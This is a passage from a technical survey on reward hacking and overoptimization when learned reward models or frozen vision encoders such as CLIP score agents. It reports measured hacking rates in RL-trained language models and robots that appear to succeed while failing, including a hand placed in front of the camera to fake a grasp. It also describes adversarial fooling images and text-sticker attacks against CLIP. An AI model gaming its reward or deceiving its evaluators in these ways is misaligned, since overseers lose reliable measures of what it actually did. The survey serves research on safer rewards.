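In most of these cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even for trained policies, so a decent correlation did not rule out hacking. The most closely correlated pairs did not lead to hacking, though, which gives some support to using better proxies. Four of the nine proxy rewards also did no harm as the networks grew. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and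 passed more checkpoints, so the score went up anyway.

Later experiments with pretrained models are more reassuring about model size. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models to decide whether to answer a question about an image or refuse because it is risky. One reward was based only on the form of the outcome and strongly favoured refusing. Another also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model from the same family judged the results.

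| Size of the trained model | Hacking, outcome-only reward | Hacking, answer-aware reward | Answers worse than before training, answer-aware reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 40.0% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 41.7% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 26.4% |

Larger models hacked less under both rewards. But with the outcome-only reward, 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers were still worse than its answers before reinforcement learning, and average quality fell. Changing the reward cut hacking by about 17 percentage points for the 2-billion-parameter model, while moving to 32 billion parameters under the original reward cut it by about 24. The judge may miss some of the same errors as the models it judged, so the exact rates are less certain than the downward trend.

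The benefit of size also depended on the learning algorithm. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave a large reward for one exact refusal phrase and a penalty for everything else. With the DAPO algorithm, hacking fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion, but with RLOO it stayed at 67–68% at every size they tested.

Other results with language models are mixed. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained against the same weak grader, which ticked off criteria for each answer. The larger models wrote better answers, but a panel of stronger models rejected a growing share of the newly ticked criteria, and this share grew at about the same rate at every size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) collects conflicting findings, including one in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized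 less than a 1-billion-parameter one when both were trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a result closer to what Gao and colleagues had expected. The paper compares four models trained against the same reward model, which reasons before it gives a score. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, reached the highest quality but began to decline after about 130 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter model began to decline after about 320 steps, and the two smaller ones peaked near the end of the recorded training. When the reward model gave a score without reasoning, larger models did better across the range.

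### A robot that earns reward without ever succeeding

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The reward at each time step was based on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model's output on whether the video showed the task as complete. This reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task in any of five runs.

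In a check before training, on clips from three demonstrations of the nut task, the reward model recognized success in only 0.6% of the finished clips and wrongly reported it in 5.3% of the unfinished ones. An unfinished clip was so about nine times as likely to earn a reward as a finished one. In a second task, putting a can in a container, the same model recognized every success but also rewarded 26.1% of the unfinished clips, often when the arm had only picked up the can.

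In Gao and colleagues' curves, true quality rises before it falls, so stopping early helps. In the nut example, the reward favoured the wrong states from the beginning, so true quality never rose and there was no gain to preserve by stopping early. In a set-up like this, more training makes the agent better at earning reward for unfinished work.

On two other tasks, Gumbsch and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-parameter judge model with a 32-billion-parameter one, and the robot's success rate stayed about the same or fell. Rewriting the instruction helped much more, raising success by up to 40% on some tasks without changing the model's weights.

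One comparison used RoboCLIP, an embedding-based objective that embeds a video of the robot and a video of a successful demonstration, then scores the robot by the dot product of the two vectors. On the four tasks tested, it led to no meaningful success, while agents with the true reward peaked at around 60–80%. Its raw scores for different successful videos of the same task varied by up to three orders of magnitude, which shows that a plain similarity score can be badly calibrated even among successes. RoboCLIP's encoder is an old video network, so these results are weak evidence about large modern encoders.

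### Larger visual reward models

The most favourable results for scale come from image generation. In *RewardDance*, the reward model compares two pictures made from the same prompt, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "yes" when asked whether the new one is better. *RewardDance* trained reward models with 1 to 26 billion parameters and used each to fine-tune two image generators. People then checked whether the pictures matched their prompts.

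| Reward model | Score of Seedream 3.0 | Score of FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 67.0 |
| 1B | 74.9 | 70.7 |
| 2B | 75.3 | 72.4 |
| 4B | 79.5 | 72.2 |
| 8B | 81.6 | 73.0 |
| 26B | 84.8 | 73.6 |

Replacing the 8-billion-parameter reward model with the 26-billion-parameter one helped the stronger generator more. Seedream's score rose by 3.2 points, while the score of a version about a fifth of its size rose by 1.8. The reward models' accuracy on unfamiliar pairs of pictures also predicted these results better than their accuracy on pairs like the training data, so benchmark scores may be an unreliable way to choose an encoder.

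As evidence that larger reward models resist hacking, *RewardDance* reports that the spread of reward scores stayed wide late in training for the largest model and narrowed early for the small ones. A narrow spread can mean that the generator has settled on one kind of picture that always scores well, so the measure detects one form of hacking, but it would miss a generator that exploited the reward differently for each prompt. The human ratings in the table are better evidence, but they cover only finished generators. They show that the larger reward models were better after that much training, not whether quality had already peaked or how much longer training could continue before quality fell.

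In *SoliReward* (2025), another study of video, reward models improved a great deal between 1 and 8 billion parameters but very little between 8 and 14 billion. On material unlike the training data, the largest model separated good videos from bad ones less clearly, possibly because it had overfitted.

*CoRe* (2026) shows overoptimization of a frozen visual reward. Over 1,000 training steps, a video generator's reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while a measure of motion in the videos fell from 68.1 to 27.8 and image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.2. Halfway through this run, the reward model was scoring generated videos above real ones. The run used an extra training term that kept the generator close to real videos. Without that term, the videos began to blur after about 15 steps and had collapsed by step 100.

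### Why the results disagree

The results disagree partly because some teams enlarged the reward model and others enlarged the agent. Gao and colleagues' main trend and the *RewardDance* result are about larger reward models, and a more accurate reward should help any agent if the amount of optimization stays the same. The results for larger agents conflict most.

The agents' starting points explain part of that conflict. Pan and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, so a larger network was mainly a better optimizer, and only the reward could teach it to merge onto the highway. A larger pretrained model is also a better optimizer, but it starts with better behaviour, and training changes that behaviour only to a limited extent. The good behaviour may therefore persist for a while under a flawed reward. This may be why hacking fell with size in Yao and colleagues' experiments, although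 they did not test that explanation separately. A robot policy trained from scratch on a CLIP reward is closer to Pan and colleagues' case.

The way researchers measure optimization pressure can also reverse a result. Suppose two agents both follow the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and β = 0.25, and the larger one starts 0.5 higher. At 4 nats of divergence, the smaller agent scores 1.0 and the larger one 1.5. But if the researcher compares them after the same number of training steps, the smaller agent may have moved 4 nats and the larger one 12.25. The larger agent's score is then 0.5 + 3.5 × (1 − 0.875), or about 0.94, so it appears to hack the reward more. Gao and colleagues compared agents at equal divergence, while *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* used training steps. That could explain why their results differ, but it may not, since Gao and colleagues' larger model moved less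 per step.

Teams also define hacking differently. A shrinking share of hacked answers, a later peak and a wide spread of scores are all good signs, but none of them implies the others. Yao and colleagues' largest model had the least hacking, but most of its answers under the outcome-only reward were still worse than before.

### What carries over to frozen encoders

The numbers from language models don't transfer to CLIP or DINOv2. The language reward models learned from comparisons made for that purpose by people or a stand-in for them, while a frozen encoder has seen no data about what this designer wants from this robot. Gao and colleagues trained proxies of every size on the same 90,000 comparisons, so their trend describes how much better a larger model learns from labels about the goal. Without such labels, a larger CLIP model gets better at matching pictures with captions, which may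 or may not lower β for kneeling or opening a drawer.

Aouad and colleagues' formula assumes that comparisons are the only source of information about which responses are good, and that the reward of one response gives no information about the reward of another. With no comparisons (M = 0), the bound is zero, so no policy could do better than chance, which would rule out embedding-based objectives. Rocamonde and colleagues' humanoid still learned to kneel, because pretraining supplied information that the formula leaves out. Nobody has worked out how many comparisons CLIP's 400 million captions are equivalent to for a given task, so the formula gives no safe budget for a CLIP reward. It becomes more relevant if a designer collects human judgements and trains a layer on top of the encoder, and the number of judgements needed then probably rises steeply with the budget.

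KL divergence from the starting policy is also a poor warning sign for a robot that learns from scratch. A large divergence is worrying in a language model because the model already writes sensible answers at the start. A humanoid controlled by an untrained network can't do anything useful until its policy has changed a lot. The best-of-n results have a closer counterpart in planning, where the agent picks the best-scoring of many candidate plans.

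The general pattern seems likely to carry over, with a better reward model postponing the decline and a small search possibly never revealing it. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) has the nearest test with CLIP itself. It generated 16, 64 or 256 images for each prompt and kept the one that scored highest under each of five reward models. With BLIP-2, another image-text model, the chosen images got worse as the number of candidates grew. With CLIP, some of the images chosen from larger sets were arguably less realistic. These findings rest on judgements of example images, and choosing the best of 256 is a small search, only about 4.5 nats.

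No published experiment seems to vary both the size of an image encoder and the strength of the optimizer. Rocamonde and colleagues compared four sizes of CLIP but trained every agent in the same way, and the test with 256 images kept its encoders fixed. Such an experiment would train agents against several sizes of CLIP for much longer than usual and have people rate the saved policies at regular intervals. It would need an easier task than kneeling, because three of the four encoders never produced a success there, which would leave no peak in performance to find.

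## Which failures does a larger encoder leave in place?

If a camera image of a failure differs from an image of success, some encoder could tell them apart, although a larger one won't necessarily do so. If the two images are identical, every encoder gives them the same score, so a better encoder can't prevent the failure. Researchers have studied encoder mistakes in far more detail than identical images, perhaps because anyone with the encoder's weights can look for mistakes without building a robot.

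### Optimizing the picture itself

CLIP's usual input is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. A program with access to the weights can calculate how a small change to each number would affect the cosine similarity used as the score. Suppose that changing one number by one brightness level, out of 255, moves the score by 0.000001. If the program changes every number by one level in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.0004. If it picks whichever direction raises the score for each number, a person still wouldn't notice that the picture had changed, but the score would rise by 0.15, about half the similarity that CLIP gives to a photograph and a caption that fit well.

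With larger changes, the picture may become unrecognizable. Most arrangements of pixels look like noise to a person, and hardly any resemble the photographs in CLIP's training data. Training lowered the scores of real photographs paired with the wrong captions, but it didn't directly affect the scores of images unlike those photographs, some of which score very high.

In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) looked for single images that CLIP would match with many texts at once. In one test, they optimized an image to maximize its lowest similarity to any of the titles of ten famous paintings.

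| Image | Similarity to the titles |
|---|---|
| Each painting, with its own title | 0.27–0.33 |
| Random noise | 0.12–0.18 |
| Optimized from noise, using the weights | 0.54–0.55 |
| Optimized from an existing picture, using the weights | 0.45–0.49 |
| Optimized without access to the weights | 0.32–0.38 |

The highest-scoring image is unrecognizable, yet CLIP gives it a higher score for "Mona Lisa" than it gives the painting itself. An optimized image can also score highly on texts it wasn't optimized for. One image optimized for 25 ImageNet categories outscored 99.9% of the real test photographs in those categories and 87% of the photographs in the other 975 categories.

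Freiberger and colleagues attribute much of CLIP's vulnerability to fooling images to the modality gap. CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of its embedding space, so even a well-matched pair has a similarity of only about 0.3, and an artificial image can get closer to the text than any real photograph does. To test this explanation, they moved the image and text embeddings each a quarter of the way towards the other. Narrowing the gap helped but didn't solve the problem. The existing fooling images then outscored only 1–3% of real photographs, but new ones optimized against the altered encoder still outscored 39–63%.

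An objective with a goal image avoids this gap, because the goal image itself gets the maximum score. But a real success rarely matches the goal image exactly. The light may change or the camera may shift a little, so a nonsense image could still score higher than the real success.

### Does robustness grow with the encoder?

Larger encoders are more robust to changes that nobody has optimized against them. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on images with shifted colours, translucent patterns, pasted objects and other alterations. They counted how often an alteration turned a correct classification into a wrong one. This rate fell by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. Larger models usually have more training data too, so the team also fitted both factors together.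 A tenfold increase in size was then associated with a drop of 12.5 points, compared with only 0.5 for the same increase in data. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest rate, at 10.3%.

This is good evidence that scale removes many accidental errors, which are the ones a weak search is most likely to find. However, Zimmerli and colleagues did not test changes calculated from the model's own weights, which they list as a limitation.

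The little evidence on such attacks is less encouraging. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) compares DINOv2 models with 22, 86 and 304 million parameters on finding defects in product images while an attacker optimizes small pixel changes against them. The smallest model did best on unaltered images, and the attack widened its lead, possibly because larger networks amplify small changes to the input. This is a single task with a particular defence in place, so it doesn't establish that larger encoders are generally easier to attack.

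Training on attacked images helps more clearly. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that CLIP encoders trained this way give similarity scores that are harder to manipulate. The scores also better match people's judgments of which of two images is more like a third. This is unusual, since such training normally lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary images. Nobody seems to have measured how the benefit changes with encoder size, up to the largest encoders. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), a related study, left out OpenCLIP's ViT-bigG for lack of computing power.

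### Written words

CLIP's scores also depend on any text in the picture. If someone adds the word "Goose" to a photograph of a cat, CLIP may classify the cat as a goose. This presumably happens because CLIP learns from captions, which often repeat words that appear in the picture.

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed hundreds of kinds of object next to sticky notes with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock with the word "taxi". The 99 encoders they tested had to choose between the object's name and the written word. Accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower than when the researchers covered up the writing, and the drop had no noticeable correlation with encoder size.

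In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured the same weakness on other image sets. The table combines both teams' results for five OpenCLIP encoders trained on two billion image-text pairs. The last column is from Westerhoff and colleagues, and the others are from Liu and colleagues.

| Encoder, smallest to largest | ImageNet, no added text | RTA-100, misleading labels | ImageNet, text added by an image editor | SCAM, sticky notes |
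|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 74.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 69.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 79.9% | 54.6% | 58.2% | 62.5% |
| ViT-H/14 | 83.8% | 53.4% | 56.6% | 63.0% |
| ViT-g/14 | 83.8% | 50.2% | 56.9% | 61.9% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 85.4% | 60.9% | 62.4% | 70.9% |

Without added text, accuracy rises by 10.6 points from the smallest encoder to the largest. With misleading text it rises much less, and on two of the three sets the middle encoders do worse than the smallest. ViT-bigG/14, the encoder size Rocamonde and colleagues used to train a humanoid to kneel, still labels 29% of the sticky-note photographs with the written word. Patch size may hide some benefit of scale, because the smallest encoder uses 16-pixel patches and the others use 14-pixel patches, and Westerhoff and colleagues found that smaller patches generally make an encoder more sensitive to text.

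Training data mattered more than size. The same ViT-B/16 network scored from 68% to 92% on the sticky notes, depending on its training dataset.

A larger language model on top of the encoder also helped. Using cosine similarity, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at its higher resolution classified only 34% of the sticky-note photographs correctly. LLaVA, a family of vision-language models built on that encoder, got 58% right with 7 or 13 billion parameters and 85% with 34 billion. Here too, the encoder's output evidently contains information that cosine similarity uses poorly.

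Liu and colleagues partly fixed the problem by muting attention heads (small components inside the encoder) that respond mainly to the shapes of letters. Average accuracy rose from 57.7% to 76.7% on the edited ImageNet pictures and fell by only 0.4 points on pictures without added text. Moving from the smallest encoder to the largest raised accuracy on the edited pictures by just 7.8 points.

### An agent that can set every pixel

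Text-to-image generators come closest to optimizing pictures directly, because they set every pixel. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of the generator Janus-Pro with different rewards. One reward, HPS, is a CLIP model fine-tuned to predict which pictures people prefer. Another uses Grounding DINO, an object detector, to check that the requested objects are present. A third, ORM, uses a multimodal language model to judge whether the picture fits the prompt.

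All three rewards left structural errors in place, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. Training for HPS also led to garish colours and unrealistic backgrounds, while the other two rewards led to plainer pictures centred on the requested objects. On the smaller generator, other measures of quality started to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps of HPS training.

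GPT-4o then rated the finished generators on a separate benchmark. The overall score gives 70% of the weight to how well a picture fits its prompt, 20% to realism and 10% to beauty.

| Reward | Overall, 1B generator | Overall, 7B generator | Realism, 7B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.278 | 0.469 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.451 | 0.475 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.329 | 0.469 | 0.517 |
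| ORM | 0.370 | 0.485 | 0.580 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.379 | 0.516 | 0.570 |

HPS improved the small generator but made the large one worse overall, although the large generator's beauty score rose from 0.553 to 0.653. The large generator began with much better pictures, so a flawed reward could do more damage. Combining HPS with the object detector gave the best overall scores in the table, but the colours stayed unnatural and many shapes stayed distorted.

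Combining rewards works best when their errors differ, and here they overlapped. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures in which only one had visible structural errors. HPS scored the clean picture higher 53% of the time, barely more than chance. The detector and the language model usually gave both pictures the same score. When the researchers added a reward designed to detect these errors, tuned on only about 200 pictures, the large generator's realism rose from 0.570 to 0.647.

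A person can see a duplicated limb, so a better reward model could learn to penalize it. *RewardDance* reported better pictures from larger reward models, but Hong and colleagues did not vary the size of their reward model, so their results don't show how much of the problem a larger one would remove.

### What a robot can bring about

A robot can't set pixels directly, which rules out many of the worst images. Freiberger and colleagues' fooling images depend on fine patterns spread over the whole picture. Cropping or partly covering the images weakens the effect, and the method worked poorly when it could change each colour value by at most 10 levels. An arm that moves cups around a table is very unlikely to produce such a pattern, though a robot with a printer or a screen might.

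Words are much easier to put in front of a camera. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) placed a sticker naming the target object in simulated homes where a robot had to fetch things. The robot used a frozen CLIP encoder to identify the target, accepting anything with a similarity of at least 0.28. Real targets scored 0.28–0.30 and other objects 0.17–0.25. The stickers scored in the same range as real targets, so no threshold could exclude them without also excluding the targets. In 40 of 59 episodes the robot picked up the wrong thing, and in 37 of those it picked up the sticker.

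The researchers made the attack easier by giving CLIP the final decision, which the robot's original software did not do, and by placing the sticker where the robot would find it before the real object. They also used only episodes in which the robot normally got at least as far as carrying the object to its destination. Still, nobody had optimized the sticker's appearance. If a plain printed word scores as high as the object, an agent rewarded with that score has a reason to bring printed words into view. No published experiment seems to show a robot learning to do this by itself.

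Most robots can earn reward without a trick of this kind, because ordinary mistakes are already rewarded. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They compared the reward models Robometer and RoboReward with the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. The table gives changes in percentage points from a starting policy that succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time.

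| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer instead | Wrong drawer opened at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

On a physical robot, policies trained with Robometer succeeded in 17.5% of trials, up from 10.8%, but they also opened the wrong drawer in 24.2%, up from 8.3%. Neither the success rate nor the usual accuracy check would have revealed this problem. Given one success and one failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, but little happened in most of the failures. When the failure was an open upper drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

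Luo and colleagues explain this with the best policy under a KL penalty. That policy reweights outcomes by e^(λr), where r is the score, much as Goldilocks' Law reweights policies. Suppose successes score 0.70, wrong-drawer attempts 0.65 and all other failures 0.20.

| Pressure λ | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 1 | 24% | 18% | 58% |
| 3 | 38% | 27% | 35% |
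| 50 | 94% | 6% | 0% |

At first, optimization makes both outcomes more common and attempts in which little happens less common. The slightly higher score of real successes starts to matter only under strong optimization. If the two scores were swapped, opening the wrong drawer would become the dominant outcome instead, so a difference of 0.05 in the score can determine whether more optimization eliminates this kind of failure or makes it happen every time. An upper drawer looks different from a middle one, so better reward models could stop making this mistake, but even models trained to judge robots still make it.

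### When success and failure look the same

In the best-known example of an ambiguous view, from 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on the judgements of people who watched short clips and chose the better one. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators rewarded it. Because the evaluators were people, an encoder that understood images as well as a person does could have made the same mistake.

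An image may barely distinguish a hand grasping an object from a hand just in front of it. Suppose the camera is a metre from the object, its image is 1,000 pixels wide, and a hand at the object's distance appears 100 pixels wide. Moving the hand 2 centimetres closer to the camera makes it look 2% wider, a difference of 2 pixels. After the program shrinks the image to the 224 pixels that CLIP accepts, the difference is less than half a pixel. Shadows might still show that the hand isn't grasping the object. But if the hand hides the place where the fingers should close, the image may contain nothing that a larger encoder could use to tell the difference.

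An ambiguous image can be good evidence of a real grasp before training and poor evidence afterwards. If 10% of an untrained robot's attempts are real grasps and another 0.5% look exactly like one, about 95% of the attempts that produce this image are real, and a high score is reasonable. But if faking a grasp is easier to learn, training might end with 10% real grasps and 60% fakes. Six out of seven attempts that produce the image would then be fake, and the frozen encoder would still give it the same high score.

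Recent reward models also make errors when the view is partial. *SOLE-R1* (2026) lists "ambiguous object states in incomplete views" as a recurring error in all the models tested, along with missing brief events and giving partial credit when objects are merely close together or lined up. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini provided the reward, robots mostly failed by finding behaviour that raised the predicted progress without completing the task. Lee and colleagues reported that Gemini Robotics-ER gave full marks for a toy still held above the towel. This is a milder case, because the image did show that the toy had not been put down.

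### What the goal leaves out

A goal can be incomplete even when the camera shows everything. For example, "open the middle drawer" doesn't mention the upper drawer. Luo and colleagues trained a robot on the simulator's record of task completion, which was accurate by definition but didn't penalize opening the upper drawer. After training, the robot opened that drawer in about 5 percentage points more attempts than before. The margin of error is nearly as large as the increase, so the effect may be small.

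Luo and colleagues' repair for the wrong-drawer problem has the same limitation. Before scoring a recording, their program re-renders it with every object not named in the instruction back in its starting position. Robometer can then no longer reward the robot for moving the wrong drawer, but the score also can't reflect any damage to the other objects. With this repair, wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points. The share of attempts in which the upper drawer opened still rose by 4.7 points, about as much as with the simulator's record.

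A goal photograph covers more than a sentence does. Along with the closed upper drawer, it shows the time of day, the position of the curtains and a coffee cup someone left on the cabinet. The designer may not care about the other details, but the photograph doesn't distinguish them from the drawer. An agent that can move the cup may gain reward by putting it back where it was in the photograph, or lose reward for leaving it in its owner's hand. A larger encoder may recognize the cup, the curtains and the drawer perfectly and still have no information about which of them the designer meant.

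The simplest failures that a larger encoder leaves in place are side effects outside the picture. If a robot backs into a vase behind the camera while opening a drawer, the image and the score are the same as if it hadn't. If the objective scores only the final image, earlier events that leave no trace in it don't affect the score either. A robot could break a plate and sweep the pieces out of view before reaching the goal.

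### How far more cameras and longer descriptions help

More cameras can help a great deal with a particular ambiguity. In the grasping example, a second camera at the side would show the 2-centimetre gap as 20 pixels, or about 4.5 after the image is shrunk, whereas the front camera showed it as less than half a pixel. Video helps too, because an object that the hand isn't holding won't move when the hand lifts. Christiano and colleagues kept the human judges and dealt with their case by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to see.

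The result also depends on how the program combines the camera scores. Suppose a real grasp scores 0.30 from each camera, while a fake scores 0.40 from the front and 0.25 from the side. If the program adds the scores, the fake ranks higher, 0.65 to 0.60, but if it takes the lower of the two, the real grasp ranks higher, 0.30 to 0.25. Taking the minimum means the agent must score well from every camera, though a real success can then go unrewarded if one camera has a poor view.

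Filming a larger area reduces detail. If a camera covers twice the width and the encoder still accepts 224 pixels, the hand shrinks from about 22 pixels to 11. No practical number of cameras can show some facts, such as how firmly the hand holds a glass or what has happened inside a closed drawer. Force sensors and other instruments can measure some of these, but someone has to think of the failure before installing the sensor.

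Longer descriptions run into a limit on length and a problem with weighting. CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, or a few dozen words. Even without this limit, a single similarity score gives each extra condition less influence. As an idealized case, suppose a description has k conditions, each with its own perpendicular direction in the embedding space, and the goal embedding weights them equally. An image that meets all of them has a similarity of 1. If it meets all but one, its similarity is

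√((k − 1) / k)

Breaking one of two conditions reduces the score to 0.71, but breaking one of ten reduces it only to 0.95, and one of fifty only to 0.99. If a designer adds "and don't scratch the table" to a long list, scratching the table may therefore lower the score less than a change in lighting would. Checking each condition separately avoids this dilution, but gives the agent more scores to exploit.

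Both remedies work best for failures that the designer can anticipate. They also depend on the agent leaving the cameras alone. A bolted-down arm may have no way to reach them, but a mobile robot that can carry a box can put it in front of a lens. Extra cameras make this harder because the agent has to interfere with all of them at once, but a more capable agent can interfere with more cameras. A recording also doesn't cover what happens after it ends. If the robot leaves a heavy pan balanced on the edge of a shelf and the pan falls the next morning, every image from the task may still have been correct.

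## Do larger encoders help agents that plan with a world model?

A planner with a world model scores predicted embeddings, so a larger encoder can help it in three ways. The embedding may contain more of what matters in the scene (perception). The world model may predict the embedding more accurately (prediction). A smaller distance to the goal embedding may more often mean real progress (agreement of the objective with the goal). The success rate depends on all three, so an increase alone doesn't show which improved.

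### How the planner chooses actions

DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC, the action-conditioned version of V-JEPA 2, go through nearly the same steps for every decision:

1. The frozen encoder turns the current camera image into an embedding z₀ and the goal image into an embedding g.
2. The planner draws many candidate plans, each a sequence of H actions.
3. For each plan, a network called the predictor computes the next embedding from z₀ and the first action. It then takes its own output and the second action as input, and so on, until it reaches the final embedding ẑ_H.
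4. The planner computes each plan's cost from ẑ_H.
5. It draws new plans that resemble the cheapest ones and repeats steps 3 and 4 for a fixed number of rounds.
6. The robot carries out the beginning of the resulting plan, the camera takes a new image, and the process starts again.

The planning cost applies each system's usual distance measure to the predicted embedding, so for DINO-WM it is

C(a₁, …, a_H) = ‖ẑ_H − g‖²

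The predictor learns from recordings of a moving robot. Given an image and the action that followed, it predicts the encoder's embedding of the next image. Its training uses no reward, so an agent can use the same world model to plan toward any goal that a photograph can show.

For step 5, both systems use the cross-entropy method, which maintains a normal distribution over plans. In each round it draws candidate plans from the distribution, keeps the few with the lowest cost, and fits a new mean and standard deviation to them. Suppose a ball is at position 0 on a line and the goal is at 2. A plan is a single number a, how far to move the ball, and the embedding is the ball's position, so the cost is (a − 2)². The method draws six candidates per round and keeps three.

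| Round | Mean and standard deviation | Candidates | Cheapest three, with costs | New mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 1 | −1.5, −0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0, 1.8 | 0.5 (2.25), 1.0 (1.00), 1.8 (0.04) | 1.10 and 0.66 |
| 2 | 1.10 and 0.66 | 0.3, 0.8, 1.2, 1.5, 1.9, 2.4 | 1.5 (0.25), 1.9 (0.01), 2.4 (0.16) | 1.93 and 0.45 |

After two rounds the ball would move 1.93, close to the right answer.

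Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, call this family of planners JEPA-WMs and test their design choices one at a time. Their planner draws 300 candidate plans per round and keeps 10. It runs 15 rounds for robot arms and 30 for two-dimensional tasks, for a total of 4,500 or 9,000 plans per decision. They then combine the best choices into their own JEPA-WM and compare it with the two older systems. All three were trained on DROID, a public collection of robot-arm recordings, and tested in a simulated kitchen without further training.

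| System | Frozen encoder | Reaching an object | Placing an object | Score on real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | DINOv2 | 19.1% | 21.7% | 39.4 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | V-JEPA 2 | 16.2% | 33.1% | 42.9 |
| Terver and colleagues' JEPA-WM | DINOv3 | 25.4% | 30.7% | 48.2 |

The kitchen results vary a lot between training checkpoints, and none is high. Terver and colleagues retrained V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor after finding an error in the code for its training loss. Planning worked much better with the retrained predictor, although the two predictors' outputs looked about equally good when decoded into images.

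### Larger encoders

Terver and colleagues compared DINOv2 encoders of three sizes (ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L). On the simulated tasks, larger encoders did not improve success overall. On Metaworld, where a simulated arm has to reach a target position, average success was 29.7% with ViT-S and 19.4% with ViT-L. Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, was a partial exception because the larger model reached a higher peak success rate.

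On DROID, performance rose consistently with encoder size, but no robot carried out the plans. The researchers gave the planner the first and last images of a recorded movement and compared its actions with the recorded ones. The score is 800 × (0.1 − E), where E is the average error in the arm's position commands, or zero if E is above 0.1. The best model's score of 48.2 corresponds to an error of about 0.040, and DINO-WM's 39.4 to about 0.051. A plan that reached the goal by a different route would lose points, so the result is only indirect evidence that larger encoders make real robots more successful.

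Terver and colleagues suggest three reasons for the lack of gain in simulation:

- The simulated tasks may be so simple that a small model already captures everything useful.
- A larger embedding space may be harder to search, because the planner has to tell nearby states apart in more dimensions.
- With a fixed training budget, a larger model gets fewer updates per parameter and may not finish learning.

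They have suggestive evidence for the second. On one Metaworld task, the relative differences in distance to the goal were about ten times smaller with ViT-L than with ViT-S. Smaller differences leave less room for prediction error, though they wouldn't matter if the predictions were perfect, since the cross-entropy method only ranks the plans. Suppose a good plan ends at a distance of 0.90 from the goal and a bad one at 1.00 with the small encoder, but at 0.99 and 1.00 with the large one. If the predictor adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03 to each distance, the planner ranks the two plans correctly 99% of the time with the small encoder and 59% of the time with the large one. A larger encoder may therefore need a better predictor just to match a smaller one.

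Terver and colleagues also widened the predictor to match the larger encoder, because a ViT-L embedding has 1,024 numbers per image patch and a ViT-S embedding has 384. The gain on DROID and the loss on Metaworld could each come from either the larger encoder or the wider predictor.

An encoder's training mattered as well as its size. At the same size (ViT-L), DINOv2 and DINOv3 clearly outperformed the video encoders V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2. Terver and colleagues think this is because DINO encoders separate objects more sharply, so a moving object changes only a few patch vectors. DINOv3 clearly beat DINOv2 only in the kitchen simulator and on DROID, where the images look most like photographs.

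The choice of vectors can matter even more. Zhou and colleagues compared a planner that used DINO's patch vectors with one that used a single vector for the whole image. Both solved nearly every maze, but on Push-T, where the block's exact position matters, the planner succeeded 90% of the time with patch vectors and 44% with the single vector.

Even patch vectors are imprecise close to the goal. In Terver and colleagues' Metaworld experiments, the arm got near the target and then oscillated around it, because the last small movements hardly changed the embedding. Adding the robot's joint and position readings to the model helped consistently, because they supplied information that the image embedding represented poorly.

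### Larger predictors

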